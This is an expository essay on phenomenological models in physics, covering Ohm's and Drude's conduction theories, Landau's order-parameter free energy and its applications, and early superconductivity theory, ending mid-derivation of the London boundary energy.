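# Phenomenological models in physics: Landau's order parameter, the search for mechanisms, and what opaque models can teach

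## What is a phenomenological model?

A phenomenological model in physics is a set of equations that relates measurable quantities. Physicists fit the constants in these equations to data instead of deriving them from the behavior of the particles that make up the system. Often they could not have derived them, because the model came decades before anyone knew how the particles behaved. Ohm's law for electric currents and the theory of elasticity both began this way.

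A leading example is the order parameter, which the Soviet physicist Lev Landau used in 1937 to describe phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in hot iron. It is a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. In 1950 he and Vitaly Ginzburg extended the idea to superconductors, metals that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Their equations predicted a good deal about these metals, though neither man knew what the electrons were doing. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked that out in 1957.

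The three found a mechanism and described it in a microscopic theory, meaning one that derives the behaviour of a whole system from its particles and the forces between them. Philosophers of science have broadly adopted a thin definition of "mechanism", which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Under this definition, a mechanism consists of a system's parts and whatever they do to one another that produces the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts include the sun, the ground and certain gases. Sunlight passes through the gases, the warm ground radiates infrared, and the gases absorb it.

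"Phenomenological" has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a common one, that a phenomenological model represents only observable properties and postulates nothing hidden. In 1968 the philosopher Ernan McMullin proposed that such models are independent of theory altogether, but the encyclopedia considers this too strong and gives the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus as a counterexample. Physicists who use this model treat the nucleus as a charged drop with surface tension, so they borrow from the theories of fluids and electricity. The model is still phenomenological in the sense that matters here, because they do not derive the drop from the protons and neutrons in it.

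### Ohm's law and the electrons behind it

In 1825 and 1826 the German physicist Georg Ohm connected test wires of different lengths, thicknesses and metals to a thermocouple, a pair of metal junctions that supplies a steady voltage when one is hotter than the other. He read the current from a galvanometer, an instrument with a magnetic needle. His readings fitted the formula

x = a / (b + ℓ),

where x is the reading, ℓ the length of the test wire, a a number that depended on the thermocouple's temperature, and b a constant of the apparatus. In modern terms a reflects the voltage and b the resistance of everything except the test wire. The familiar version is V = IR: the voltage V between the ends of a conductor equals the current I times a constant R, the resistance.

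Anyone who has measured a resistance R once can predict the current at other voltages, and can calculate the currents in a large network from the resistance of each piece. For a wire, R grows with the length and shrinks with the cross-section, so one number, the metal's resistivity, is enough for every wire of that metal at a given temperature. That number has to come from measurement. Ohm's law doesn't explain why copper conducts about six times better than iron, or why a hot copper wire resists more than a cold one. Ohm did not know what moves through the wire, since J. J. Thomson discovered the electron only in 1897.

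Three years after that discovery Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny charged balls that fly about at random and bounce off the fixed ions. An electric field E pulls on each electron with a force eE, where e is the size of its charge. On average an electron has flown for a time τ since its last collision and has gained momentum eEτ. Whatever it gained earlier averages out, because a collision sends it off in a random direction. Dividing by the electron's mass m gives an average drift velocity of eEτ/m. If there are n free electrons per unit of volume, the current through each unit of cross-section is

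J = n e × (eEτ/m) = (n e² τ/m) E.

If τ does not depend on E, the current is proportional to the field, which is Ohm's law. Drude could assume that τ is independent of E because the field adds very little to the electrons' existing speed.

The derivation replaces Ohm's single fitted constant with a combination of four quantities. Physicists can determine three of them (n, e and m) independently. The fourth, τ, must be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds to match the measured conductivity of copper at room temperature. The derivation also gives a prediction that Ohm's law does not. Electrons take roughly the time τ to respond to a change in the field, so in copper the current should lag noticeably behind a field that oscillates several trillion times a second.

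Drude's theory also connected two previously separate laws. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz had found that the ratio of heat conductivity to electrical conductivity is about the same for different metals at the same temperature. One would expect such a ratio if the same electrons carry both heat and charge, and Drude calculated a value close to the measured one.

The agreement was partly luck. Drude had made errors that cancelled, and when Hendrik Lorentz corrected a factor of two, the prediction got worse. The theory also gave the wrong heat capacity for metals and, for some of them, the wrong sign for the Hall effect, the sideways voltage that appears when a current flows through a magnetic field. Arnold Sommerfeld corrected the heat capacity prediction in 1927 by applying quantum statistics to the electrons. A year later Felix Bloch showed that electrons travel as waves through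 a regular lattice of ions without bouncing off each ion. They scatter from impurities, defects and the thermal vibrations of the lattice, which is why a copper wire's resistance rises when it is heated. Drude had derived a correct law from collisions that mostly do not happen. Deriving a known law from a proposed mechanism is therefore fairly weak evidence for that mechanism, and Drude's mistake became clear only through the theory's further predictions about heat capacity and the Hall effect.

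### Three things "understanding" can mean

When physicists are asked whether they understand a model, they may have in mind whether people can follow its equations, whether its constants have a known physical meaning, or whether anyone knows where it stops working. Ohm's law around 1850 did well on the equations and badly on the rest. A schoolchild could follow V = IR. Nobody could say what R measured inside the metal, and nobody had grounds, apart from trying, for saying how far the law would hold. (Neural networks, with their millions of fitted numbers, usually fall short on all three.)

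The missing limits caused trouble. At a scientific meeting in Belfast in August 1874, the physicist Arthur Schuster described experiments that made him suspect a deviation from Ohm's law. According to P. M. Harman, the editor of *The Scientific Letters and Papers of James Clerk Maxwell*, the British Association for the Advancement of Science then set up a committee, Maxwell devised the tests, and George Chrystal carried them out at the new Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Chrystal first compared the resistances of five coils and found a very small apparent deviation. He then sent strong and weak currents alternately through the same wires many times a second, using a pair of electric tuning forks to switch between them. By May 1876 Maxwell could write to Schuster that the law had passed the tests.

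Davies and Marsh (1985) explain in *Ohm's law and the Schuster effect* that Schuster's anomaly arose because he used tangent galvanometers, which are built for steady currents, with alternating ones. Establishing this took most of two years, and there was no theory of conduction that anyone could have used to judge whether a deviation of that size was plausible.

Albert Einstein considered this one of the main advantages of theories that start from atoms. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) quotes his view that phenomenological theories "can only have an approximate significance". His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. People could already follow the equations of the older laws of heat, but kinetic theory showed where those laws cease to apply and produced definite values for the size of atoms. The same work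 adds that phenomenological physics need not be deficient for lacking such unity, and suggests that good science keeps both approaches in balance.

Knowing the mechanism behind a law does not permanently settle where the law stops applying. In the early twentieth century physicists expected Ohm's law to fail at the scale of atoms, but by 2012 researchers had found that it still held in silicon wires four atoms wide and one atom high.

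### Effective theories and a disputed border

An effective theory is valid over a limited range of sizes or energies, which physicists can state in advance, and its constants summarize what happens at smaller scales. The theory of elasticity, for example, describes how a steel beam bends, as long as the bending is smooth over distances much larger than an atom. A few stiffness constants represent the combined effect of all the forces between the atoms.

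The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that such a theory can be useful even when nobody has derived it from a deeper theory, or when no deeper theory is known. Astronomers use general relativity, for example, without an accepted quantum theory of gravity. Physicists can write down some effective theories, such as the equations of fluid flow, almost entirely from symmetries and conservation laws. They may then calculate the constants from a microscopic theory or fit them to experiment, so the same equations can start out phenomenological and later be derived.

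This makes it hard to draw a firm line between phenomenological and microscopic theories. Drude's theory is microscopic as an explanation of Ohm's law but phenomenological about what electrons collide with, because τ is a fitted number and attempts to say more about the collisions within Drude's picture failed. McKenzie allows that one might call every microscopic theory an effective theory, and considers the choice of what counts as "microscopic" subjective.

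Sergej Pankratow (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling in Physics*, goes further and classes classical mechanics and even quantum mechanics as phenomenological. One of his reasons is that physicists describe a quantum measurement as a sudden jump into a new state, and no microscopic equation in the theory produces the jump. He also objects to treating phenomenology as an inferior stage that physicists must always reduce to first principles. But if every theory is phenomenological, the word no longer marks the plain difference between Landau's work and that of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer. It seems better to treat the label as relative. A theory is microscopic with respect to a phenomenon if it derives that phenomenon from smaller parts, even if it assumes the laws those parts obey.

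McKenzie also describes a historical order, which he calls common but not unique. Physicists begin with phenomenology, classifying systems and fitting curves to data. Someone then proposes a toy model, which uses as few ingredients as possible to show what is sufficient to produce the effect. Effective theories come next, and finally someone derives the effective theory from a microscopic one, or at least uses the microscopic theory to justify it. McKenzie takes this order as a warning against rushing to the last step just because computers have become more powerful.

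The order is a generalization from examples, most of them successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often a fitted curve leads to further understanding. McKenzie notes that some empirical relations are artefacts of curve fitting or data selection, and asks how wide a range a power law must cover to be meaningful.

### Iron, heat and symmetry

A phase is a state of matter with characteristic properties, such as ice, liquid water or magnetized iron, and a phase transition is the change from one phase to another. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C and regains it on cooling. The way the atoms' magnetism lines up changes at that temperature, but the atoms and their crystal arrangement stay the same.

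Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disturbs the alignment. Physicists weigh the two effects with the free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements of the atoms look the same from outside. A system at fixed temperature settles into the state with the lowest F. When T is small the energy term decides, and the atoms line up. When T is large the entropy term decides. There are vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so the alignment disappears.

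The Ising model, a toy model of magnetism from the 1920s, allows a rough calculation. It replaces the atoms with arrows on a grid, each pointing up or down. A pair of neighbours contributes energy −J if the arrows agree and +J if they disagree. On a square grid there are two such pairs per arrow, so complete order has energy −2J per arrow and no entropy. In complete disorder the energies cancel on average, and the entropy per arrow is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The two free energies are equal when 2J = kT ln 2, or T ≈ 2.9 J/k.

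Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the transition near 2.3 J/k. The rough estimate is too high because it leaves out the partly ordered states in between. It also makes the transition look sudden, whereas in the model Onsager solved, as in real iron, the magnetization shrinks continuously to zero. Before Onsager, many scientists doubted that forces between neighbours alone could line up arrows at opposite ends of a large grid. For decades physicists also dismissed the Ising model as irrelevant to real magnets because it ignores the quantum nature of magnetic forces.

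The transition also changes the symmetry of the iron. A symmetry is an operation that leaves something unchanged. For example, flipping every arrow in the Ising model leaves the energy unchanged. Above the transition temperature, the state also has this symmetry, because on average as many arrows point up as down. Below it, most arrows point one way and the state no longer has the symmetry, which physicists call symmetry breaking. Up and down have the same energy, so a tiny disturbance during cooling can determine which way most arrows point. Real iron has six equivalent directions instead of two, along the axes of its crystal. It usually divides into regions magnetized in different directions, which is why an ordinary nail does not attract other nails.

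The magnetization within one such region is zero above 770 °C and nonzero below, so it is an order parameter. Calculating it from the atoms means adding up the contributions of an enormous number of arrangements. Onsager managed this only for a two-dimensional grid with no external magnetic field. Landau had avoided the sum seven years earlier by writing the free energy as a function of the magnetization alone.

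## How does Landau's order parameter work?

### Averages in place of atoms

Two older theories had already replaced the sum over arrangements with an average. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals tried to explain why gases condense. An ideal gas of N molecules in a volume V has the pressure NkT/V, and that formula has no room for a liquid. Van der Waals corrected it twice:

p = NkT / (V − Nv) − w (N/V)².

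Here v is the space that each molecule takes up, which leaves less for the others. The second correction is for attraction. Molecules about to hit the wall are pulled back by the ones behind them, so they hit it more gently, and w measures the strength of this pull. Below a certain temperature, the equation allows a dense fluid and a thin one to exist at the same pressure. Van der Waals had to fit v and w to each substance, and the equation is not very accurate. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) recounts that it was still good enough for Heike Kamerlingh Onnes to estimate the properties of very cold helium and design the first apparatus that liquefied it.

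The French physicist Pierre Weiss applied a similar idea to magnets in 1907. The neighbours of an atom in iron exert a fluctuating magnetic influence on it. Weiss replaced this influence with a steady "molecular field" proportional to the average magnetization. For the arrows of the Ising model, with no magnet nearby, the average m then has to satisfy

m = tanh(Tc m / T).

The function tanh gives the average direction of a single arrow in a field, from −1 (always down) to 1 (always up). The average m appears on both sides of the equation because each arrow contributes to the field that aligns the others. Above the temperature Tc, the only solution is m = 0. Below Tc there are two more solutions, equal in size and opposite in sign, and both have lower free energy than m = 0.

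Sardella (2010), in *Breaking the symmetry. The first steps of a new way of thinking*, calls Weiss's approach phenomenological because Weiss did not derive the molecular field from forces between atoms. Werner Heisenberg traced those forces to quantum mechanics only in 1928. Physicists also applied this approach to alloys. In some alloys of two metals, the atoms alternate regularly at low temperatures and mix at random at high ones. In 1934, W. L. Bragg and E. J. Williams described this change with a "degree of order" that falls from 1 to 0 as the alloy warms.

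### The expansion

Landau's 1937 theory covers all these cases with one formula. He saw that in each of them the material loses a symmetry on cooling, and he wrote η for the order parameter. In a continuous transition η starts from zero, so near Tc it is small, and the first few terms of a power series should describe the free energy well enough:

F = F₀ + c₁η + c₂η² + c₃η³ + c₄η⁴ + …

F₀ contains everything unrelated to the order, such as the ordinary vibrations of the atoms.

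Symmetry removes half of the terms. Flipping every arrow in a magnet turns η into −η and leaves the free energy unchanged. The terms in η and η³ would change sign under the flip, so c₁ and c₃ must be zero. The coefficient c₄ has to be positive, since otherwise F would keep falling as η grew and the series would need further terms to stop it. That leaves c₂. Above Tc the lowest free energy is at η = 0, which requires a positive c₂, and below Tc it is somewhere else, which requires a negative one. The simplest function that changes sign at Tc is a(T − Tc), where a is a positive constant. With b for c₄, the free energy is

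F = F₀ + a(T − Tc)η² + bη⁴.

Plotted against η, this is a bowl above Tc, with its lowest point at zero. Below Tc the middle of the bowl rises into a hump with a valley on either side, and the material settles in one of the valleys. Their positions follow from setting the slope to zero:

2a(T − Tc)η + 4bη³ = 0, so that η = 0 or η² = a(Tc − T)/2b.

The order parameter therefore grows as the square root of Tc − T. The coefficients in the formula for F vary smoothly with temperature, and the sharp corner at Tc appears only in the position of the minimum.

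Putting this η back into the formula gives the free energy of the ordered phase, F₀ − a²(Tc − T)²/4b. The entropy is minus the slope of the free energy against temperature, so ordering lowers it by a²(Tc − T)/2b. This reduction is zero at Tc, so the transition has no latent heat. The specific heat is T times the slope of the entropy, which gives the ordered phase an extra a²T/2b. On heating through Tc, the specific heat therefore drops abruptly by a²Tc/2b.

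A small external field h adds −hη to the free energy and tilts the curve. The slope condition becomes

2a(T − Tc)η + 4bη³ = h.

Above Tc the η³ term is negligible, and η = h/[2a(T − Tc)]. Below Tc the material is already at a minimum of the free energy with nonzero η, and the field shifts η by a further h/[4a(Tc − T)]. The response just above Tc is twice as large as the response the same number of degrees below, because the free energy curves upward twice as steeply around each minimum below Tc as around the single minimum above it.

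Sardella reports that the theory strongly influenced Soviet physicists, while Western physicists underrated it for some years. The war had cut communications. Some physicists also doubted whether the series converges and whether any smooth function could reproduce the singular behaviour at a transition.

### A magnet in numbers

Weiss's approximation supplies values for a and b. In the Ising model it gives each arrow an average energy of −½kTcη², where η is now the average m. If a fraction (1 + η)/2 of the arrows point up, the entropy per arrow is k(ln 2 − η²/2 − η⁴/12 − …). Putting both into F = E − TS gives

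F = −kT ln 2 + ½k(T − Tc)η² + (kT/12)η⁴ + …

This has Landau's form, with a = k/2 and, close to Tc, b = kTc/12. The coefficient of η² changes sign at Tc, where entropy begins to outweigh energy.

With these constants, η² = 3(Tc − T)/Tc. If a magnet's Tc is 1,000 K, then at 990 K η² is 0.03 and η is about 0.17, so the magnet has about 17% of its full magnetization. At 960 K, four times as far below Tc, it has about 35%, twice as much. The specific heat jumps by 1.5k per atom at Tc, half the contribution from atomic vibrations in a typical solid at such temperatures. If each atom is as strong a magnet as a single electron, a field of 0.1 tesla produces an alignment of about 0.67% at 1,010 K and adds about 0.34 percentage points to the existing 17% at 990 K.

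At 500 K the same formula gives η = 1.22, which would be more than complete alignment. Weiss's full equation gives 0.96. Users have to remember that the series is meant for small η, because the formula still produces values outside that range.

Kadanoff remarks that in one sense Landau's theory contains nothing new, since earlier theories of individual transitions already contained all its results. The advance was that physicists no longer had to derive a, b and Tc from those theories. For the square grid of arrows, Weiss's approximation gives a Tc of 4J/k, far above Onsager's exact result of about 2.3J/k. A physicist using Landau's formula avoids this error by measuring Tc instead of calculating it.

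### What goes in and what comes out

But the theory cannot predict Tc, or even whether there is one. Tolédano (2006), in *Basic ideas of Landau's theory of phase transitions*, says that the theory starts from the existence of a transition as an experimental fact. One could write the same polynomial for a single chain of Ising arrows, which never orders above absolute zero.

So a physicist puts in the fact of the transition, the symmetry of the hot phase, an order parameter, the assumption that F is smooth, and three numbers. The results are these:

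| Quantity | Landau's result | Fitted constants involved |
|---|---|---|
| Order parameter below Tc | √(a(Tc − T)/2b) | a/b, Tc |
| Latent heat | none | none |
| Jump in specific heat | a²Tc/2b | a, b, Tc |
| Response to a small field above Tc | 1/2a(T − Tc) | a, Tc |
| Response to a small field below Tc | 1/4a(Tc − T) | a, Tc |

There are more results than constants, which is why this is more than curve fitting. The response above Tc fixes a, and the growth of the order parameter then fixes b. After that the jump in specific heat and the response below Tc are predictions, and they can fail. The square root and the factor of two do not depend on the constants at all, so they should hold for every continuous transition of this type, whatever the material. (Very close to many transitions the square root is wrong, for reasons that physicists worked out only around 1970.)

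Other results come from symmetry alone and need no knowledge of the forces involved. Tolédano imagines a crystal whose unit cell is a box with a square base, with negative ions at the corners and a positive ion in the centre. As the crystal cools, the central ion moves off centre. If its displacement is (x, y, z), the symmetry of the box allows only two squared terms, one in z² and one in x² + y². Each term has its own coefficient, and the ion starts to move when one of the coefficients reaches zero. It therefore begins to move either vertically or horizontally, unless the pressure has exactly the value at which both coefficients reach zero together.

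Landau also concluded, more broadly, that a material either has a given symmetry or lacks it. The Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel believed that a crystal could become gradually more disordered until it turned continuously into a liquid. Landau objected that a crystal lacks symmetries that a liquid has, so the symmetry has to change at a definite point. In 1984 Philip Anderson called this the first theorem of solid-state physics.

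### Choosing the order parameter

Everything above assumes that someone has already found the right η. For iron this was easy, because people had known about its magnetization for centuries. In an antiferromagnet, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, so the total magnetization is zero both above and below the transition. A physicist who expanded the free energy in the total magnetization would see no ordering. The right η is the magnetization with its sign reversed on every second atom, and a physicist has to suspect the alternating pattern before thinking to measure it.

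Kadanoff writes that finding order parameters took "much effort and ingenuity", and his examples span more than a century of work in physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Symmetry helps, as with Tolédano's ion, where the order parameter is the displacement whose squared term changes sign. But this only selects from a list of candidates that someone must first draw up. In superconductors nothing visible lined up or moved, so Ginzburg and Landau had to postulate a quantity whose physical meaning they did not know.

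A liquid and a gas each look the same in every direction and, on average, at every point, so condensation breaks no symmetry. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) points out that the density can still serve as an order parameter. Kadanoff uses the difference between the density and its value at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Landau's expansion works with that choice, even though his argument from broken symmetry does not apply.

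Landau also let η vary from place to place. He added a term proportional to the square of its gradient, so that variations in η raise the free energy. In a magnet, this term keeps the boundary between two oppositely magnetized regions from being infinitely thin.

### Abrupt transitions in liquid crystals and ferroelectrics

Many transitions are abrupt, and two changes to the polynomial can describe them. Where no symmetry connects η with −η, the series keeps its cubic term:

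F = F₀ + a(T − T₀)η² − cη³ + bη⁴.

For positive η the cubic term pulls the free energy down, and on cooling it makes a second valley while the bowl at η = 0 still exists. The second valley sinks until the two are level. Setting both the slope and F − F₀ to zero shows that this happens at

T₁ = T₀ + c²/4ab,

where the order parameter jumps from 0 to c/2b and the material gives off latent heat. Between T₁ and T₀ the disordered phase is no longer the most stable one, but a small dip still holds it in place. It can survive there for a while, as supercooled water does.

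The liquid crystals in display screens behave this way. Their molecules are rods that drift as in a liquid but, in the ordered phase, point roughly along a common axis. The usual measure of this order is 1 when all the rods lie along the axis, 0 when they point at random, and −½ when they all lie at right angles to it. Positive and negative values describe different arrangements, so a cubic term is allowed. In 1969 the French physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes applied Landau's expansion to these materials. His order parameter was a tensor, a small table of numbers that records the direction of the axis as well as the degree of alignment. The cubic term makes the transition abrupt, but only weakly so, with T₁ and T₀ typically about a degree apart.

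The other change leaves the symmetry between η and −η intact. If the coefficient of η⁴ is negative, the series needs a sixth power to keep η from growing without limit:

F = F₀ + a(T − T₀)η² − bη⁴ + cη⁶,

with a, b and c all positive. Now the valleys on both sides form before the bowl has gone. They become level with it at T₁ = T₀ + b²/4ac, and η² jumps from 0 to b/2c.

Ferroelectrics are crystals in which positive and negative ions shift in opposite directions below some temperature, which gives the crystal an electric polarization. In the 1940s Ginzburg in Moscow and Albert Frederick Devonshire in Britain used the polarization as the order parameter for barium titanate. As this crystal cools, it goes through three transitions, and the polarization points first along an edge of the cubic cell, then along the diagonal of a face, and finally along the diagonal of the whole cube. Devonshire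 accounted for all three transitions with one polynomial in the three components of the polarization, in which only the coefficient of the squared term changed with temperature.

### A free energy learned from simulations

Physicists usually choose the terms in such a polynomial from experience. In *Machine learning Landau free energy potentials*, Pulzone, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) used a computer to choose them for lead titanate, a ferroelectric with an abrupt transition at 760 K. Their data came from simulations of at least about 5,000 atoms. The simulated crystal has its transition near 510 K, which is a large error, but they wanted to test whether a short polynomial could reproduce the behaviour of the simulated material.

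They simulated the crystal at 21 temperatures, with 27 random electric fields at each, and recorded the polarization in all 567 cases. In equilibrium, the slope of the free energy with respect to the polarization equals the applied field. Each case therefore gives equations that are linear in the unknown coefficients, so ordinary least squares finds the best values in one step. This was fast enough for them to try more than 16,000 polynomials.

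How well the polynomials fitted the equations was a poor basis for ranking them. Of two polynomials with five coefficients each, the one with the smaller error had its minimum in the wrong place at 510 K, so it gave the crystal a polarization that it should not have had. The researchers therefore added a second test. At each temperature and field, they found the polynomial's minimum and compared the polarization there with the simulated one. They scored each polynomial by its largest mismatch. On this test, polynomials with more than 17 coefficients did worse as coefficients were added, although their fit to the equations kept improving.

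The five-coefficient polynomial that did best on the second test is close to what Devonshire might have written by hand. For a polarization P along one edge of the cell, in coulombs per square metre, one of its terms drops out and the rest come to

F = F₀ + 0.741(T − 507)P² − 27.6P⁴ + 147P⁶

in megajoules per cubic metre. The quartic coefficient is negative, so the transition is abrupt. The formulas above put it at about 508.5 K, less than two degrees above T₀, with P jumping from 0 to 0.31. At absolute zero the polynomial gives P = 0.99, the same as the simulation. Pulzone and colleagues describe the agreement over the whole range of temperatures as essentially perfect, though for closer accuracy right at the transition they needed additional terms.

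Lead titanate stretches noticeably along its polarization, so they then fitted a larger set of more than 69,000 models that included the crystal's strain. The simplest acceptable one had 14 coefficients, two of which depended on temperature. They used it to predict what would happen if the crystal could not deform at all, although every case in the training data had a strain of at least half a percent. It predicted that the polarization would point along the diagonal of the cube instead of an edge, and that it would set in continuously, at around 450 K. New simulations of the rigid crystal agreed with all three predictions.

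So little was enough largely because symmetry rules out most of the possible polynomials. Up to the eighth power, it allows only ten combinations of the three polarization components. The motions of all the other atoms affect only the values of the coefficients. For instance, the simulation's own energy formula stopped at the fourth power of the atomic displacements, while the free energy needs a sixth power to describe the abrupt transition. The researchers credit the predictions beyond the data partly to the models' simple, physically motivated form.

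Landau's justification covers only part of this success. He assumed a small order parameter, but the polarization of lead titanate is large at low temperatures. The polynomial's success there is an empirical finding, strictly about a simulation of the crystal. That simulation was itself built from low-order polynomials, which may have made it easier to imitate than a real crystal. The computer also had a large advantage because Pulzone and colleagues chose the variables for it, polarization and strain, and it searched only for the terms that connect them.

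## What could be predicted about superconductors without a mechanism?

### Zero resistance, and no magnetic field inside

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes in Leiden found that the electrical resistance of mercury disappears at about 4.2 K. Tin, lead and many other metals also lose their resistance, each below its own critical temperature Tc (3.7 K for tin and 7.3 K for lead). A current in a superconducting ring keeps flowing with nothing to drive it. Casalbuoni (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Superconductivity*, reports that physicists have observed such currents for up to a year without measuring any decrease, which puts the decay time above 100,000 years.

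In 1933, Landau argued against the obvious guess, in Drude's terms, that electrons in a superconductor stop colliding. He pointed out that electrons just above Tc still scatter, and he found it implausible that every interaction should switch off at one temperature (Schmalian, 2010, *Failed theories of superconductivity*).

The magnetic field inside a metal that merely had no resistance would depend on the metal's history. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which in such a metal starts currents that cancel the change. The field inside could therefore never change, except in a thin layer at the surface. If the metal were cooled before a magnet was brought near, the field would stay out, but if it were cooled with the magnet already there, the field would stay in even after the magnet was removed. Physicists took these "frozen-in" fields for granted, partly because of a misleading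 experiment on a hollow sphere that Kamerlingh Onnes and Willem Tuyn reported in 1924.

In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld cooled tin and lead in a magnetic field and found that the metals pushed the field out. An ideal superconductor therefore has zero field inside it, and its state depends only on the temperature and external field, not on its history. That makes superconductivity a phase in the same sense that magnetized iron is, so physicists can write down a free energy for it.

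They can also measure this free energy with a magnet. Keeping out a field B costs an energy of B²/2μ₀ per unit of volume, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. Above a critical field Bc, the cost exceeds what the metal gains by being superconducting, and it returns to normal. So Bc²/2μ₀ is the difference in free energy between the two phases. Experimenters found that Bc falls with temperature roughly as a parabola,

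Bc(T) = Bc(0) [1 − (T/Tc)²],

with Bc(0) at a few hundredths of a tesla for metals such as tin.

### Two fluids in one metal

In 1934 Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir described a superconductor as a mixture of two electron fluids, a normal one and one that flows without resistance. They called the normal fraction x and assumed a free energy of

F = −√x (γT²/2) − (1 − x) g.

The constant γ comes from the specific heat of the normal metal, and g is the energy per unit volume that the metal gains when all its electrons are in the superfluid. The only justification for the square root was the results it gave.

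Setting the slope with respect to x to zero gives √x = γT²/4g. The normal fraction reaches 1 when T² = 4g/γ, so this must be Tc², and below Tc, x = (T/Tc)⁴. The free energies of the two phases then differ by g[1 − (T/Tc)²]². Setting this difference equal to Bc²/2μ₀ gives exactly the parabola above. The predicted specific heat at Tc is three times that of the normal metal, roughly what experimenters measured.

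The model also connects a superconductor's thermal and magnetic properties. Since g = γTc²/4, the critical field at absolute zero must be Tc√(μ₀γ/2), where Tc and γ are both measured without a magnet. For tin, this gives about 0.031 tesla, very close to the measured value.

But the assumed free energy implies that the specific heat below Tc falls as T³, and measurements in 1954 showed that it falls exponentially at low temperatures. Casalbuoni remarks that this free energy has almost nothing to do with the one physicists later derived from the microscopic theory. As with Drude's collisions, a good match to known results had been weak evidence for the underlying assumption.

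### The London equations

The brothers Fritz and Heinz London took up the magnetic side in 1935. They began with the equation for electrons that never collide. An electric field E then accelerates them steadily, so the current density j grows at the rate

dj/dt = (ne²/m) E.

Combined with Faraday's law, which relates the electric field to the change in the magnetic field, this becomes

curl (dj/dt) = −(ne²/m) dB/dt,

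where the curl of a quantity measures how strongly it circulates around a point. The equation concerns only changes, so it permits any frozen-in field. The Londons objected that an equation of this kind "gives nature more freedom than it wants". They removed the time derivatives and postulated

curl j = −(nₛe²/m) B,

where nₛ is the density of superconducting electrons.

The expulsion of the field follows in two steps. Suppose the metal fills the space to the right of x = 0 and the field runs parallel to its surface. The current then also runs along the surface, at right angles to the field, and the new equation reduces to dj/dx = −(nₛe²/m)B. Ampère's law, which gives the magnetic field of a current, reduces to dB/dx = −μ₀j. Differentiating the second and inserting the first gives

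d²B/dx² = B/λ², with λ = √(m/μ₀nₛe²),

and the solution that does not blow up inside the metal is B = B₀e^(−x/λ). The field dies away over the penetration depth λ. With 10²⁸ superconducting electrons per cubic metre, λ is 53 nanometres, and typical measured values are around 50. Five such lengths below the surface, less than 1% of the field remains.

In Gorter and Casimir's model, the density of superconducting electrons, nₛ, is proportional to 1 − (T/Tc)⁴. The penetration depth λ is then only 3% longer at half the critical temperature than at absolute zero, but 70% longer at 0.9 Tc and five times as long at 0.99 Tc. Casalbuoni describes the agreement with experiment as very good.

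The new equation was also compatible with Felix Bloch's proof that electrons in their lowest-energy state carry no current, which had seemed to rule out any theory of superconductivity. Bloch assumed that there was no magnetic field, but the Londons' current exists only when there is one.

### Did the London model come from theory?

Philosophers of science have argued over this episode since 1995, when Cartwright, Shomar and Suárez used it in *The tool box of science* against the view that scientists build models by taking a general theory and adding corrections that the theory itself suggests, as one adds friction to an ideal pendulum. They argued that the Londons discarded the frozen-in fields because of Meissner's result, and that electromagnetic theory gave the Londons no reason to do so. They concluded that this kind of model building is independent of theory in its methods and aims.

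Steven French and James Ladyman disagreed in 1997. Maxwell's equations, which include the laws of Faraday and Ampère, are essential to the derivation. The old and new equations also imply the same relation between the rates of change of current and field. In French and Ladyman's view, the Londons learned from the experiment which parts of the old account to keep, and were guided in the rest by an analogy with diamagnets, materials in which an applied field sets up currents that oppose it. Suárez and Cartwright (2007), in *Theories*, defended their use of the example. They accepted that theory had helped in constructing the model, but denied that the theory had already contained it.

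Potters, in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning*, went back to the papers and letters and found that both camps rely on the same doubtful story, in which Meissner and Ochsenfeld showed that superconductors are diamagnets and this insight led the Londons to their equation. The brothers still called the experimental finding very uncertain. An early attempt to repeat it was inconclusive, and the clearest confirmation came only in 1935. The Londons relied as much on the thermodynamics of Gorter and Casimir as on the experiment, and that thermodynamics made sense only if the transition was reversible and left no frozen-in fields. Fritz London told Casimir in 1937 that this work had drawn him to superconductivity. Diamagnetism appears at the end of the 1935 paper, after the equations, and the brothers later warned against taking the comparison too literally. Gorter recalled that some colleagues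 in Holland thought the Londons had merely fixed a constant of integration.

Potters considers the choice between "driven by theory" and "driven by phenomena" misguided, because in 1935 neither the phenomenon nor the meaning of the equation was settled. Electromagnetism and the mechanics of free electrons lead to an equation that permits frozen-in fields, and the record does show that the Londons restricted it on the basis of measurements and a thermodynamic argument. Cartwright and colleagues are right that the Londons did not derive this step from electromagnetic theory. But calling the work independent of theory goes too far, because thermodynamics is also a theory and the London equation gives a penetration depth only when combined with Ampère's law.

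### Strong fields and the edge of a superconductor

The Londons treated nₛ as fixed at a given temperature, the same at every point and in every field. In his Nobel lecture, *On Superconductivity and Superfluidity*, Ginzburg (2003) recalls that he had worked out by 1944 that the theory does not apply in fields close to Bc, which weaken the superconductivity. Blatter and Geshkenbein (2004) note in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2003* that the theory also gave the wrong critical fields for thin films.

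The other failure concerned the boundary between a normal region and a superconducting one. The two can exist side by side when the field in the normal region equals Bc. Deep inside the superconductor, the energy gained by superconductivity then exactly pays for keeping the field out. Near the boundary, however, the field penetrates to a depth of about λ, so the metal saves part of the cost of expelling it. In the London theory it still receives the full gain, because nₛ is constant right up to the edge. Adding up the contributions gives a boundary energy of

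−λBc²/2μ₀

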